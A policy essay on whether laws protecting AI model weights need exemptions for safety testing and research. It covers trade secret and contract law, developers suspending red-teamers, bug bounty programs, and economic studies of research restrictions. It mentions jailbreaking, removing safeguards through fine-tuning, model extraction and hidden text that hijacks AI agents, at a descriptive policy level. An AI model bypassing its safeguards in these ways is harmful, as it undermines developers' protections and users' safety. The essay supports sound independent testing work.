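# Research and safety-testing exemptions in laws that protect AI model weights

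## How the law protects model weights today and what an exemption would change

A research exemption permits specified research that would otherwise violate an exclusive right, which is a legal power to stop others from copying, using or extracting something. Copyright and patent law have long had such exemptions, but the question is newer for AI models. Developers and lawmakers, especially in the United States, want stronger legal protection for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), mainly because they worry about copying by Chinese competitors. That protection could also restrict people who test the models for dangerous behavior, examine their inner workings, repeat published experiments or make other software work with them. Whether the law should exempt that work depends partly on what it already forbids.

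### Weights and access to them

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, the design that determines how those numbers combine, are enough to run the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files, a small one for the architecture and a much larger one for the weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the weights file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to smuggle out of a company. A thief who succeeded would have the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took.

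Most users of a frontier model have no access to its weights. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and users have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. They accept terms of service when they sign up, and the developer can monitor, limit or close their accounts. Whoever holds the weights has white-box access, and can inspect or modify both the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. According to the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, once a developer releases weights, other people can adapt the model cheaply, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. The developer also can't take the copies back.

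Four invented projects show how differently the same rule can fall on different research:

- Project A sends 20,000 safety-test queries through one ordinary account.
- Project B studies a model's internal activations and needs its weights.
- Project C trains a small model on 50,000 outputs of a large one to see which traits pass on. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation.
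- Project D measures how much of a model an outsider can infer through its public interface. It comes close to model extraction, which means recovering a model's capabilities or parameters by querying it.

### What existing law forbids

Trade secret law is the main legal protection for model weights. Under the US federal statute, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that frontier weights comfortably meet this test. The law forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft or hacking, and also forbids using or disclosing it afterwards. Violators can go to prison. In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing large amounts of confidential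 material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. According to Toner, this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the weights stay secret, so a developer that publishes its weights gives it up. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, and nobody knows yet whether mass querying of a hosted model counts as reverse engineering or as misappropriation. Tishler found no published decision on that question. In the closest case, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot took 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that it may be improper to collect more quotes than any human could, even if each quote is public. Project C's 50,000 outputs are few by comparison, but a test based on what a human could feasibly collect does not set a numerical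 limit for researchers.

Copyright protects original human expression, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that in most cases they do not. Training sets the values automatically, while the developer makes only high-level choices about data and method. Weights are also functional, in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright excludes procedures. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no one can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether a trainer's choice of data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship. Developers can now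 deliberately edit some behaviors, which slightly strengthens the case for authorship, but Henderson and Lemley point out that such edits affect only a small part of what a model does.

A developer could also argue that its weights contain compressed copies of material it owns. Authors and publishers are making much the same argument against AI companies in court, so few developers will want to help them prove it. Copyright in the software that runs the model is more secure but does little to protect the weights, because other software can load them. Distillation mostly escapes copyright too. It copies a model's behavior but none of its files, as Karim (2026) observes in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, and the model's outputs have no human author.

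Patents let an owner stop others from making, using or selling a claimed invention, even people who arrived at it independently. A patent may cover a training method or a technical application, but the law firm Dreyfus (2026) holds that a trained model is not patentable in itself without a further technical effect. Developers have reasons to avoid patents anyway. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy mentions in a Written Description blog post, *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), that the patent system can disclose an invention within 18 months, that weights are easy to keep secret, and that a patent owner would struggle to detect infringement.

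Contracts fill some of the gap. Terms of service commonly forbid using a model's outputs to train a competitor. When Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, the legal wrong it identified was a breach of those terms. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. If Project C's team posts its 50,000 outputs online, a company that never accepted the terms can train on them. Some American courts also refuse to enforce terms that recreate copyright-like control over material outside copyright. A federal judge rejected X Corp.'s claims against the data scraper Bright Data on this ground in 2024. Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which such contracts nearly always survive this challenge. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or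 an injunction over its terms. Developers instead suspended accounts, which can end a researcher's work as effectively as a lawsuit.

Computer-misuse law targets intruders, such as a hacker who goes after the weights. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer, or a closed part of one, without authorization. A customer who breaks the developer's rules does not necessarily violate the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people with lawful access do not commit the offense merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That matters for red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. A few scholars have argued that persuading a model to answer requests it would normally refuse could amount to unauthorized access. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the tester bypasses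 no password and only asks questions that the developer hoped the model would decline.

Anti-circumvention rules ban bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The American rule, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, gives model weights only weak protection because they may not be copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office also took the view in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention.

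Taken together, these laws are strict against someone who steals the weights file, but it is much less certain how well they protect against someone who only queries the model. Most of the pressure for new law comes from the second case, although the loss is smaller. Toner told the Senate that distillation can shorten or replace stages of a rival's training but cannot be used to steal a model wholesale.

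### Four kinds of stronger protection

One possibility is a new property right, which might resemble the European Union's database right. That right lets the maker of a database forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of it for 15 years, and a substantial new investment in changing the contents starts a new term. A Wolters Kluwer post argues that the right could already cover weights, and could then reach anyone who fine-tunes a model and passes it on. Dreyfus flatly disagrees. The difficulty is that, when measuring investment, the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but excludes money spent on creating it. The post replies that weights are numbers that in some sense already exist in the training data, but this is strained because training computes values that nobody had before. Even if the argument succeeded, only makers based in the EU would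 benefit. A legislature could write a right without these limits, and it would bind everyone, including people who never accepted any terms.

A wider trade secret remedy would instead treat breach of the terms of service, or harvesting by bot, as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that US law already allows this, because only people who own a product outright may reverse engineer it, and a customer of a hosted model does not own the model. According to Rutgers University's account of her work, Hrdy warns that this reading could turn a breach of contract into misappropriation, which carries harsher remedies and can make third parties liable. She argues that federal law, which permits reverse engineering, overrides any contrary state law.

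Lawmakers could also ban extraction itself without settling ownership. This avoids the copyright question, but the ban would have to distinguish rivals from researchers by something other than technique, because Projects C and D use the same techniques as a rival on a smaller scale. Even Project A might look suspicious to the developer, because testing and distillation both involve many structured queries and stored outputs, as Tishler notes of companies that use one model to check another.

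Sanctions punish named actors without creating property rights in model weights. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April 2026 White House memorandum that promises to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable, and H.R. 8283, a House bill that would create a public list of attackers and authorize the president to block their assets. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A milder bipartisan bill, reported that month in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), would have the government write guidance on such attacks. Just Security warns that blocking a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that build on its openly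 released models, and an academic laboratory that studies the same models could face some of those questions.

### What an exemption can do

People use the word "exemption" for three different things. A research exemption in the strict sense makes an act lawful, so the owner of the exclusive right has no claim. Under a safe harbor, the act may still break a rule, but nobody may sue or prosecute people who meet stated conditions. Some versions also stop the developer from suspending them. An access duty requires the developer to let others test or inspect its model.

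For Project A, the choice between them is partly practical. The project already has an account and mainly needs the developer not to interfere. A statute that makes its queries lawful would remove the threat of a lawsuit, but it would not require the developer to answer them, so the developer could still close the account. Only an access duty or a safe harbor that covers suspension would address that. The same is true for Projects C and D.

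Project B is harder. Suppose a legislature creates an exclusive right in weights and adds a clause that permits copying and analyzing them for research. The clause would let the team study the weights, but they are on the developer's servers, and the developer could still refuse to share them. If the team broke into the servers or persuaded an employee to leak the weights, trade secret and computer-misuse law would still apply, because the clause is an exception only to the new right.

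The clause would matter if Project B chose a model whose developer has published the weights. Researchers can download such models today and study them under their licenses. A new exclusive right could make every copy depend on the owner's permission, and the exemption would then restore researchers' current freedom. For closed models, Project B needs an access duty or a willing developer. Neither has to involve sending out the weights file. The NTIA mentions giving weights only to vetted researchers, and Toner describes auditors who work inside a company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. Any access duty would also have to respect her distinction between test results and risk analyses, which developers can share with little competitive harm, and the models themselves, which are among their most sensitive assets.

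### Where the debate starts

Henderson and Lemley oppose creating a new right, and without one there would be no new restriction to exempt research from. They argue that private control over uncopyrightable weights and outputs chills good-faith research and shields incumbents from competition, and that statutes should instead target harmful uses directly. Under a new right, a researcher whose work falls outside the exemption may also be worse off than under current law. Henderson and Lemley admit that their approach leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse. But trade secret claims, terms of service and account suspensions already affect research, so there could still be a case for a safe harbor even if legislatures never create another right.

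Others would accept a new property right with research exemptions written into it. Secrecy protects such an expensive asset poorly, because the secret may be gone after a leak spreads, and contracts do not bind people who never agreed to them. A property right would survive disclosure. It could also help developers who publish their weights, because, as Wolters Kluwer notes, it would let them enforce license conditions that may now rest on contract alone. In this view, research exemptions are a normal part of such a right, as they are in patent and copyright law. The risk is that a legislature has to describe permitted research before it knows what methods researchers will need.

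A third group would make the right strong and leave testing to governments and to evaluators whom developers invite. Every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and some test results are too dangerous to publish. The federal government is already building parts of such a system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would set up a regulator to run evaluations of advanced models, and they report a White House deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Such a system need not exclude other researchers, and Toner, who favors government and third-party access for sensitive information, also wants more disclosure to the public. But a developer who chooses its evaluators has some say over what they study. It might never commission Project D, whose results could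 show rivals how much its interface reveals. How serious a loss that would be depends on what uninvited researchers find and whether developers have obstructed them.

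## Checking whether independent testing has been obstructed

AI developers have suspended outside testers several times, but in every known case they relied on their control over accounts, not on an exclusive right. An exemption would leave that control intact.

These suspensions matter because outside testers find flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 studies of models that companies had already released. Some showed that safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data. In others, researchers removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own interface, in ways the developer could not detect.

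### Suspensions, accusations and silence

The most detailed case involves the image generator Midjourney. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a Hollywood film artist, began testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted images, and the AI critic Gary Marcus joined the project. Marcus and Southen report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that in two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable film and game characters, some from prompts that named no film or character. The single word "screencap" produced near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results. He reported more from a second account, and Midjourney banned that too, followed by two others he opened to finish the work. It kept the subscription fees. Marcus wrote at the time that the company had also wiped Southen's history.

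Midjourney gave no reason for the bans. Marcus and Southen think it wanted to suppress their findings, and the timing fits, but the later bans may have enforced a limit of one account per user. TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service?* quotes an older version of the company's terms that already included this limit.

Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause that prohibits using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, under threat of legal action or a permanent ban. Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms, confirms the change. Previously, Midjourney had threatened legal action only if an infringement cost it money. The new clause could apply to a tester who asks for near-copies to show that the model makes them. But the clause protects the rights of others, such as film studios, and does not depend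 on Midjourney having any rights in its own model.

Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection have also suspended accounts during public-interest research, though Midjourney did so most often. Their paper omits most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or which rule the companies applied.

OpenAI has also accused a tester of hacking, while defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The newspaper showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce its articles almost word for word. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI sought dismissal by alleging that this testing amounted to hacking.

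Other researchers got little or no answer. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research and received no reply. They add that companies' research access programs often don't tell applicants they were rejected. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes an earlier team that reported a flaw in several commercial language models. The team heard little back, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

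Researchers made similar complaints to the US Copyright Office when they asked it to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the anti-circumvention rule. According to the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), they described query limits, blocked prompts and undocumented changes to models during tests. They also said that some researchers had dropped projects for fear of losing accounts or facing legal claims. Opponents, including groups that represent copyright owners, replied that the real obstacle was the terms of use. The Office largely agreed, and denied the request because it attributed the problem to the companies' control of their platforms. It also noted that the researchers had cited work on openly released models but had not identified any case in which someone had hindered that work.

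### Developers' terms in 2024 and since

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They asked how much access each company gave researchers, whether it protected them from legal claims, and how it enforced its rules.

Only OpenAI and Meta gave access to more than their models' final outputs. OpenAI revealed the scores its model gave to the five most likely next words, and Meta released its weights. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no legal safe harbor for testers. Anthropic and Meta had one for security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, but each reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial tests if the tester reported any harmful output. OpenAI came closest to full protection. After reading a draft of the paper, it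 extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the wording left the scope unclear. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing a suspension.

Since then, companies have made it easier to report flaws. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. More than a third of the companies had no channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. But two-thirds of the policies that mentioned them included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the other policies. The researchers classed nine companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, as active supporters of such reports.

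Whether companies accept a report depends on the type of flaw. Of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to get around its safeguards, only three accepted reports of it. Google's reasons for not accepting them were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. But nine of the ten companies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, probably because their own intellectual property was at risk. Companies might therefore be more willing to accept reports from Project D than from Project A, as long as Project D's team reports to the company first. Excluding jailbreaks from a reward program doesn't by itself forbid testing for them, but testers can't assume that the program's legal protection covers such testing.

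The general terms, which apply to every user, remain restrictive. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, forbid four things that bear on research:

- bypassing safety measures
- extracting output automatically
- reverse engineering the models
- using output to develop competing models

Project A would probably break the first two rules. Project C would probably break the second, and also the fourth if its small model counted as a competitor. Project D risks breaking the ban on reverse engineering, although that ban doesn't apply where the law prohibits such a ban. The other three rules have no such exception. OpenAI may close an account for a breach, or because the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The user may appeal. Separate terms govern its interface for businesses and developers.

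Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". They prohibit automated tools, which would stop Project A at the start, and still contain the clause on intellectual property. They make no exception for research. The current terms replace the older prohibition on "competitive research" with one on using the service to develop or offer competing products, and this change may help academics.

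Other companies have added restrictions. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X, the social media platform that hosts the Grok chatbot, would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. Anthropic changed its usage policy in October 2026, and TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned* quotes a new ban on "sustained and needless" abuse of its model Claude. A researcher who studies how a model responds to long mistreatment could argue that the abuse was not needless, but Anthropic would judge that argument first.

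### Two social media disputes as analogies

Social media companies have taken stronger action against researchers than AI developers are known to have taken. These disputes are only analogies, because they concerned data about users and advertising rather than model behavior.

New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. It cited its ban on automated collection and its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied publicly that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

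In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other claims. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group had to defend itself for eight months before the dismissal.

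Longpre and colleagues cite the history of social media as a warning and point out that AI developers have even more control than social media platforms. Researchers can often read public posts without the platform's help, but they need an account to query a closed model, and its answers are not public.

### What an exemption would have changed

The table groups the disputes by the company's grounds for acting and shows whether an exemption from an exclusive right in model weights would have helped.

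| Dispute | Ground | Would an exemption have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney's bans on Southen | Contract, though Midjourney gave no reason | No |
| Suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection | Probably contract | No |
| OpenAI's accusation against the *New York Times* | Computer misuse | No |
| Unanswered questions and applications | Refusal of access | No |
| Llama 2's license condition on litigation | Intellectual property license | Perhaps |
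| Facebook and the Ad Observatory (analogy) | Contract and privacy | No |
| X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (analogy) | Contract and computer misuse | No |

An exemption would have resolved none of these disputes, with the possible exception of one over a condition in the license for Meta's Llama 2 model. According to Longpre and colleagues, the license ends a user's access if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation. If Meta had an exclusive right in the weights, an exemption might let a researcher keep studying a downloaded copy after the license ended. Nobody has reported Meta enforcing this condition against a tester.

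This result weakens the case for an exemption less than it seems to. Developers have no clear exclusive right in weights today, so they could hardly have used one against researchers. Their use of contracts is some indirect evidence of how they might use a stronger power.

The main reason for an exemption is to prevent future obstruction, and this reason is strongest for openly released models. Longpre and colleagues found that testers favored Llama models partly because they could run the models on their own machines, where nobody could suspend the testers for breaking a usage policy. Project B also depends on being able to test models this way, and a new exclusive right could take that ability away.

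### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they are trying to stop misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. At that scale, a company can't investigate every user's motives in depth. Work described as research can also be dangerous. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off the researchers in September 2026. Rivals also collect outputs in bulk. The Verge Today reports that in March 2024 Midjourney banned all employees of its competitor Stability AI after blaming someone there for an outage caused by mass copying of prompts and images.

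Developers can also point to the routes they offer for outside testing. OpenAI's bounty program rewarded reports of 409 security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI (2026) then opened a second program for safety problems, such as hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, has published a standard safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if others sue them.

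These programs are evidence against the claim that developers are hostile to all outside testing, but they are less useful to people who want to choose their own questions. OpenAI's public safety program excludes jailbreaks, though the company invites work on some of them through private campaigns on subjects it selects. Its program on biological risks requires testers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a finding that could help someone make a weapon than for one like Southen's, which mainly threatened a company's reputation and legal position.

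### How reliable the record is

Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers who want companies to adopt safe harbors. Southen wrote the 2024 policy comparison with 22 co-authors, some of whom also gave evidence to the Copyright Office, which quotes the same paper. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) and a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, also argue for safe harbors. Counting these as separate confirmations would overstate how much has been documented. The published terms are easy to verify, but the evidence for suspensions other than Southen's is mostly the authors' word.

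The sample is also skewed, because Longpre and colleagues drew their account of researchers' experiences from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who decided against safety research, lacked access or feared legal liability. That omission could make obstruction look rarer than it is, though the authors' own interest in the subject could have the opposite effect.

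Some evidence suggests that obstruction has been limited. Researchers have published many successful attacks on systems whose terms prohibit such attacks, and Longpre and colleagues concede that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. There is also no reported case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher over testing, but this is weaker evidence because a company that can close an account in minutes has little reason to sue.

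Deterrence is the hardest part to measure, since an abandoned project usually leaves no record. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers choose milder attacks or test text instead of images to avoid trouble. The concentration of testing on Llama and OpenAI models might be another sign of deterrence, but it could also be because Llama's weights allow deeper study and OpenAI's products have many users.

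A ban can also cut a researcher off from services unrelated to the research. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google changed the terms of its coding tool Antigravity after a developer's entire Google account was suspended. Users who break the tool's rules will now lose access only to the tool. The developer was not a safety tester, but the case led several others to ask whether they should use Google's AI with their main accounts. Someone planning Project A would have more reason to worry, because the project involves deliberately provoking behavior that the rules prohibit.

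Anthropic's total does not show how many of the people it banned were researchers. If one ban in a thousand were a mistake, 1,450 accounts would have been wrongly banned in six months, and nobody outside the company could tell whether any of them belonged to safety testers. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many suspended users said on appeal that they were doing research, and how many of them got their accounts back.

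## Estimating how much exclusive rights deter research

Nobody has measured how an exclusive right in model weights would affect research, because no clear right of that kind exists yet. But economists have measured the effects of similar restrictions on genes, laboratory mice and patented inventions. Most found that the restrictions reduced later research by between a fifth and a third, while one careful study of gene patents found almost no reduction. The most likely explanation is that some owners could keep researchers away from what they needed, while others held only a legal claim that researchers could ignore.

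### Two studies of human genes

Between 2001 and 2003, the American company Celera sold access to human genes that it had sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project reached them. It protected the data mainly by contract. Anyone who viewed the data had to agree not to commercialize or redistribute it, and companies needed a license for any product based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project resequenced it and posted the sequence online.

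In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 other genes sequenced in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories used 3% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first.

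Williams therefore ran two more tests. One followed the same genes before and after they left Celera's control. The other compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003, because the two groups had attracted similar attention in earlier decades. The genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to diseases and other traits in 2008. Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30%, but the individual estimates for publications range from about 12%, with controls for earlier papers and for the gene's location, to 45% in the before-and-after test.

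Celera's terms already contained something like a research exemption, because academics could use the data freely for noncommercial work. Some may still have avoided the data. One scientist told Williams she was not sure whether she could share it with her graduate students. Others hoped their work would have commercial uses and could not tell whether it still counted as academic. The study found that research fell despite the exemption, but it does not separate the decline in academic research from the decline in company research, so it cannot show how well the exemption worked.

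Patents on genes, by contrast, had no important average effect on later research, according to Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* Earlier studies of intellectual property had found losses of upwards of 30%, according to the economics blog Digitopoly in *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014). Companies tend to patent the more valuable genes, so Sampat and Williams looked only at genes that someone had tried to patent, and compared successful applications with failed ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Applicants are matched with examiners largely by luck, so a difference in later research between the genes that lenient and strict examiners handled should be due to the patents.

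The two studies share a field, an author and similar measures of research, so the type of restriction is a plausible explanation for their different results. A gene patent discloses the sequence, and a scientist can use it without contacting the owner. But Celera gave its data only to people who accepted its terms.

### Easier access to patented mice

DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox switches off genes in chosen tissues, and Onco makes mice prone to cancer. To get a license, a laboratory had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit its sharing of mice with colleagues, and promise DuPont part of the revenue from any commercial result. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, persuaded DuPont to drop these demands for academic research. According to the American Economic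 Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee to get a mouse.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. They followed citations to the papers that first described 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice, and compared them with citations for 2,041 mice that the agreements did not affect. Most of the comparison mice were made with a third technique, knock-out. The University of Utah had patented this technique but never enforced the patent, and a nonprofit supplier, the Jackson Laboratory, sold the mice at about cost. The study therefore mostly compares patented techniques whose owner restricted access with one whose owner did not.

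The 2009 version of *Of Mice and Academics* found that citations to the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase grew from 22% in the first three years after a transition period to 43% later, so researchers were not just publishing work they had held back. Most of the increase came from scientists who had not cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The mice also appeared in work on new topics. A survey of a field's existing researchers could easily miss the research lost when exclusive rights keep newcomers out, because it would not include them.

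These agreements are the closest thing to a test of a research exemption. They left DuPont's patents in force, and the Cre-lox agreement, which NIH has published, covers only noncommercial biomedical research and excludes agricultural uses. But they also made the mice easier to obtain, so the effect of legal permission is hard to separate from the effect of supply. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, and by 27% for Onco mice, which the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying in defiance of DuPont. The larger increase for Cre-lox mice suggests that supply mattered a great deal, though that figure rests on only 28 mice. The increase for Onco mice suggests that legal permission mattered as well.

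### Patents that scientists ignore

Surveys of biomedical scientists also suggest that patents alone rarely stop academics. For *Where Excludability Matters*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007) received answers from 507 academic researchers, 93 of whom worked in three heavily patented fields. About 7% said the number of patents on what they needed had been more than moderately important in choosing a recent project. Among the 37 who worked on drugs and other therapies, the figure was about 20%. Agres, in *Tying Up Science*, reports that only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents. Many thought a research exemption protected them, although a US court had made clear in 2002 that no general exemption did.

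Survey respondents had more trouble getting materials, such as cell lines. *View from the Bench*, a shorter report on the survey by the same researchers, found that 19% of respondents had their most recent request refused. Whether the material was patented made little difference, but refusals were more common when the supplier was a scientific competitor or had a history of commercial activity, or when the material was costly to provide. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) distinguishes legal excludability, the right to keep others out, from practical excludability, the ability to do so easily and cheaply. A scientist can keep materials from a rival by not answering an email, whereas a patent owner has to find the infringer and be willing to sue.

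These surveys have no comparison group and record only the obstacles that scientists noticed. Lei, Juneja and Wright object in *Patents versus patenting* that the case against blaming patents rests on indirect inference. The agricultural biologists they surveyed thought that the spread of intellectual property had seriously harmed their research. But the survey received only 93 responses, from four institutions, and had a response rate of 25%.

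Companies pay more attention to patents. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied rulings on patent validity by the US appeals court that specializes in patent cases. The court assigns judges at random, and some are more likely than others to invalidate a patent, so the study could separate the effect of losing a patent from the quality of the invention. After the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited the invention about 50% more often. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology, and it came entirely from small firms building on the inventions of large ones. So a purely legal right can deter people if they expect the owner to enforce it.

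The table puts the results on one scale, the share of possible research that was missing while a restriction lasted. If research rises by 50% when the restriction ends, that share was a third.

| Study | Restriction | Could researchers avoid the owner? | Research missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Celera's contract | Not until the gene became public | 20–30% |
| Murray and colleagues | Cre-lox patents | Rarely | 32% |
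| Murray and colleagues | Onco patents | Often, at some legal risk | 21% |
| Galasso and Schankerman | Patents tested in court | Sometimes, at the risk of a lawsuit | 33% |
| Sampat and Williams | Gene patents | Usually | About zero |

Practical control explains much of the pattern, but not the result for patents tested in court. The researchers there were mostly companies, which are better targets for a lawsuit than university laboratories. The patents were also unusual because their owners had already gone to court over them.

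### From mice and genes to models

The developer of a hosted model has more practical control than DuPont had, because scientists could pass a mouse to a colleague, while users cannot pass on a hosted model and the developer can close any account. A new exclusive right would therefore add little to what already deters Project A. It might add more deterrence for Projects C and D, because one team ends up with 50,000 outputs and the other with a partial reconstruction of the model, and the right could still apply to these after the developer closes their accounts.

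Openly released models are closer to patented genes, because Project B's team can work without the developer's help. If no one enforced the right, many academics would probably ignore it. But they could not ignore it for long if developers could order websites to remove copies, or if universities required a license before a project could start. Most universities were wary of unlicensed mice even when a colleague was willing to share them. For open models, the effect of a new right depends heavily on whether websites and universities enforce it.

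AI testing also differs from genetics in who benefits. Celera and DuPont could profit from research that built on their property. Williams attributes the lost research mainly to failed bargaining over licenses that could have benefited both sides. Celera may not have known what it would cost another company to develop a test, and a company that described its idea to Celera risked having it copied. A tester who wants to show that a model gives dangerous advice may have nothing to offer the developer, since publishing the result could drive away customers. The loss of this kind of research could be larger than any in the table. However, developers already pay for reports of some flaws.

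Another difference is that few teams test AI models. Many laboratories study human genes, so if one gives up on a question, another may take it up. If a single team stops testing a model, there could be nobody left working on a question.

Deterred researchers may also switch subjects instead of stopping. Williams warns that some of the research missing from Celera's genes may have moved to other genes, so total research may have fallen by less than her estimates suggest. AI researchers could likewise switch to models with more permissive owners. That would do little harm to a general study of how neural networks learn, but it is a serious problem for safety testing. The developers who most restricted research would face the least scrutiny, and tests of other developers' models may not reveal the flaws in theirs.

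It is harder to estimate from these studies how much an exemption would harm developers. Murray and colleagues found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But a scientist who makes a mouse for an experiment has different motives from a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and the agreements still allowed DuPont to charge commercial users. Williams adds that Celera may have started sequencing because it hoped to sell its data, and that its entry may have brought forward research on the whole genome.

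A new right without an exemption could plausibly reduce independent research on openly released models by up to about a third, or have no measurable effect. For hosted models, the additional reduction is probably below 10%, because most of the deterrence already comes from the developer's control over accounts. No study directly supports the 10% figure. In both cases, research intended to expose a developer's mistakes could decline more.

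Researchers could narrow this range before any legislature acts by repeating the mouse study when a developer tightens or loosens the license on open models already in use. They would count the papers that use those weights before and after the change, and compare them with papers on models of similar age and ability whose licenses stayed the same. They would count first-time users and unfavorable findings separately, because the losses are likely to be largest there. If a stricter license made almost no difference, the result would resemble the one for patented genes. A fall of 20% or more would be closer to the result for DuPont's mice, and would be strong evidence that a new right needs an exemption.

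## Listing the research acts an exemption has to cover

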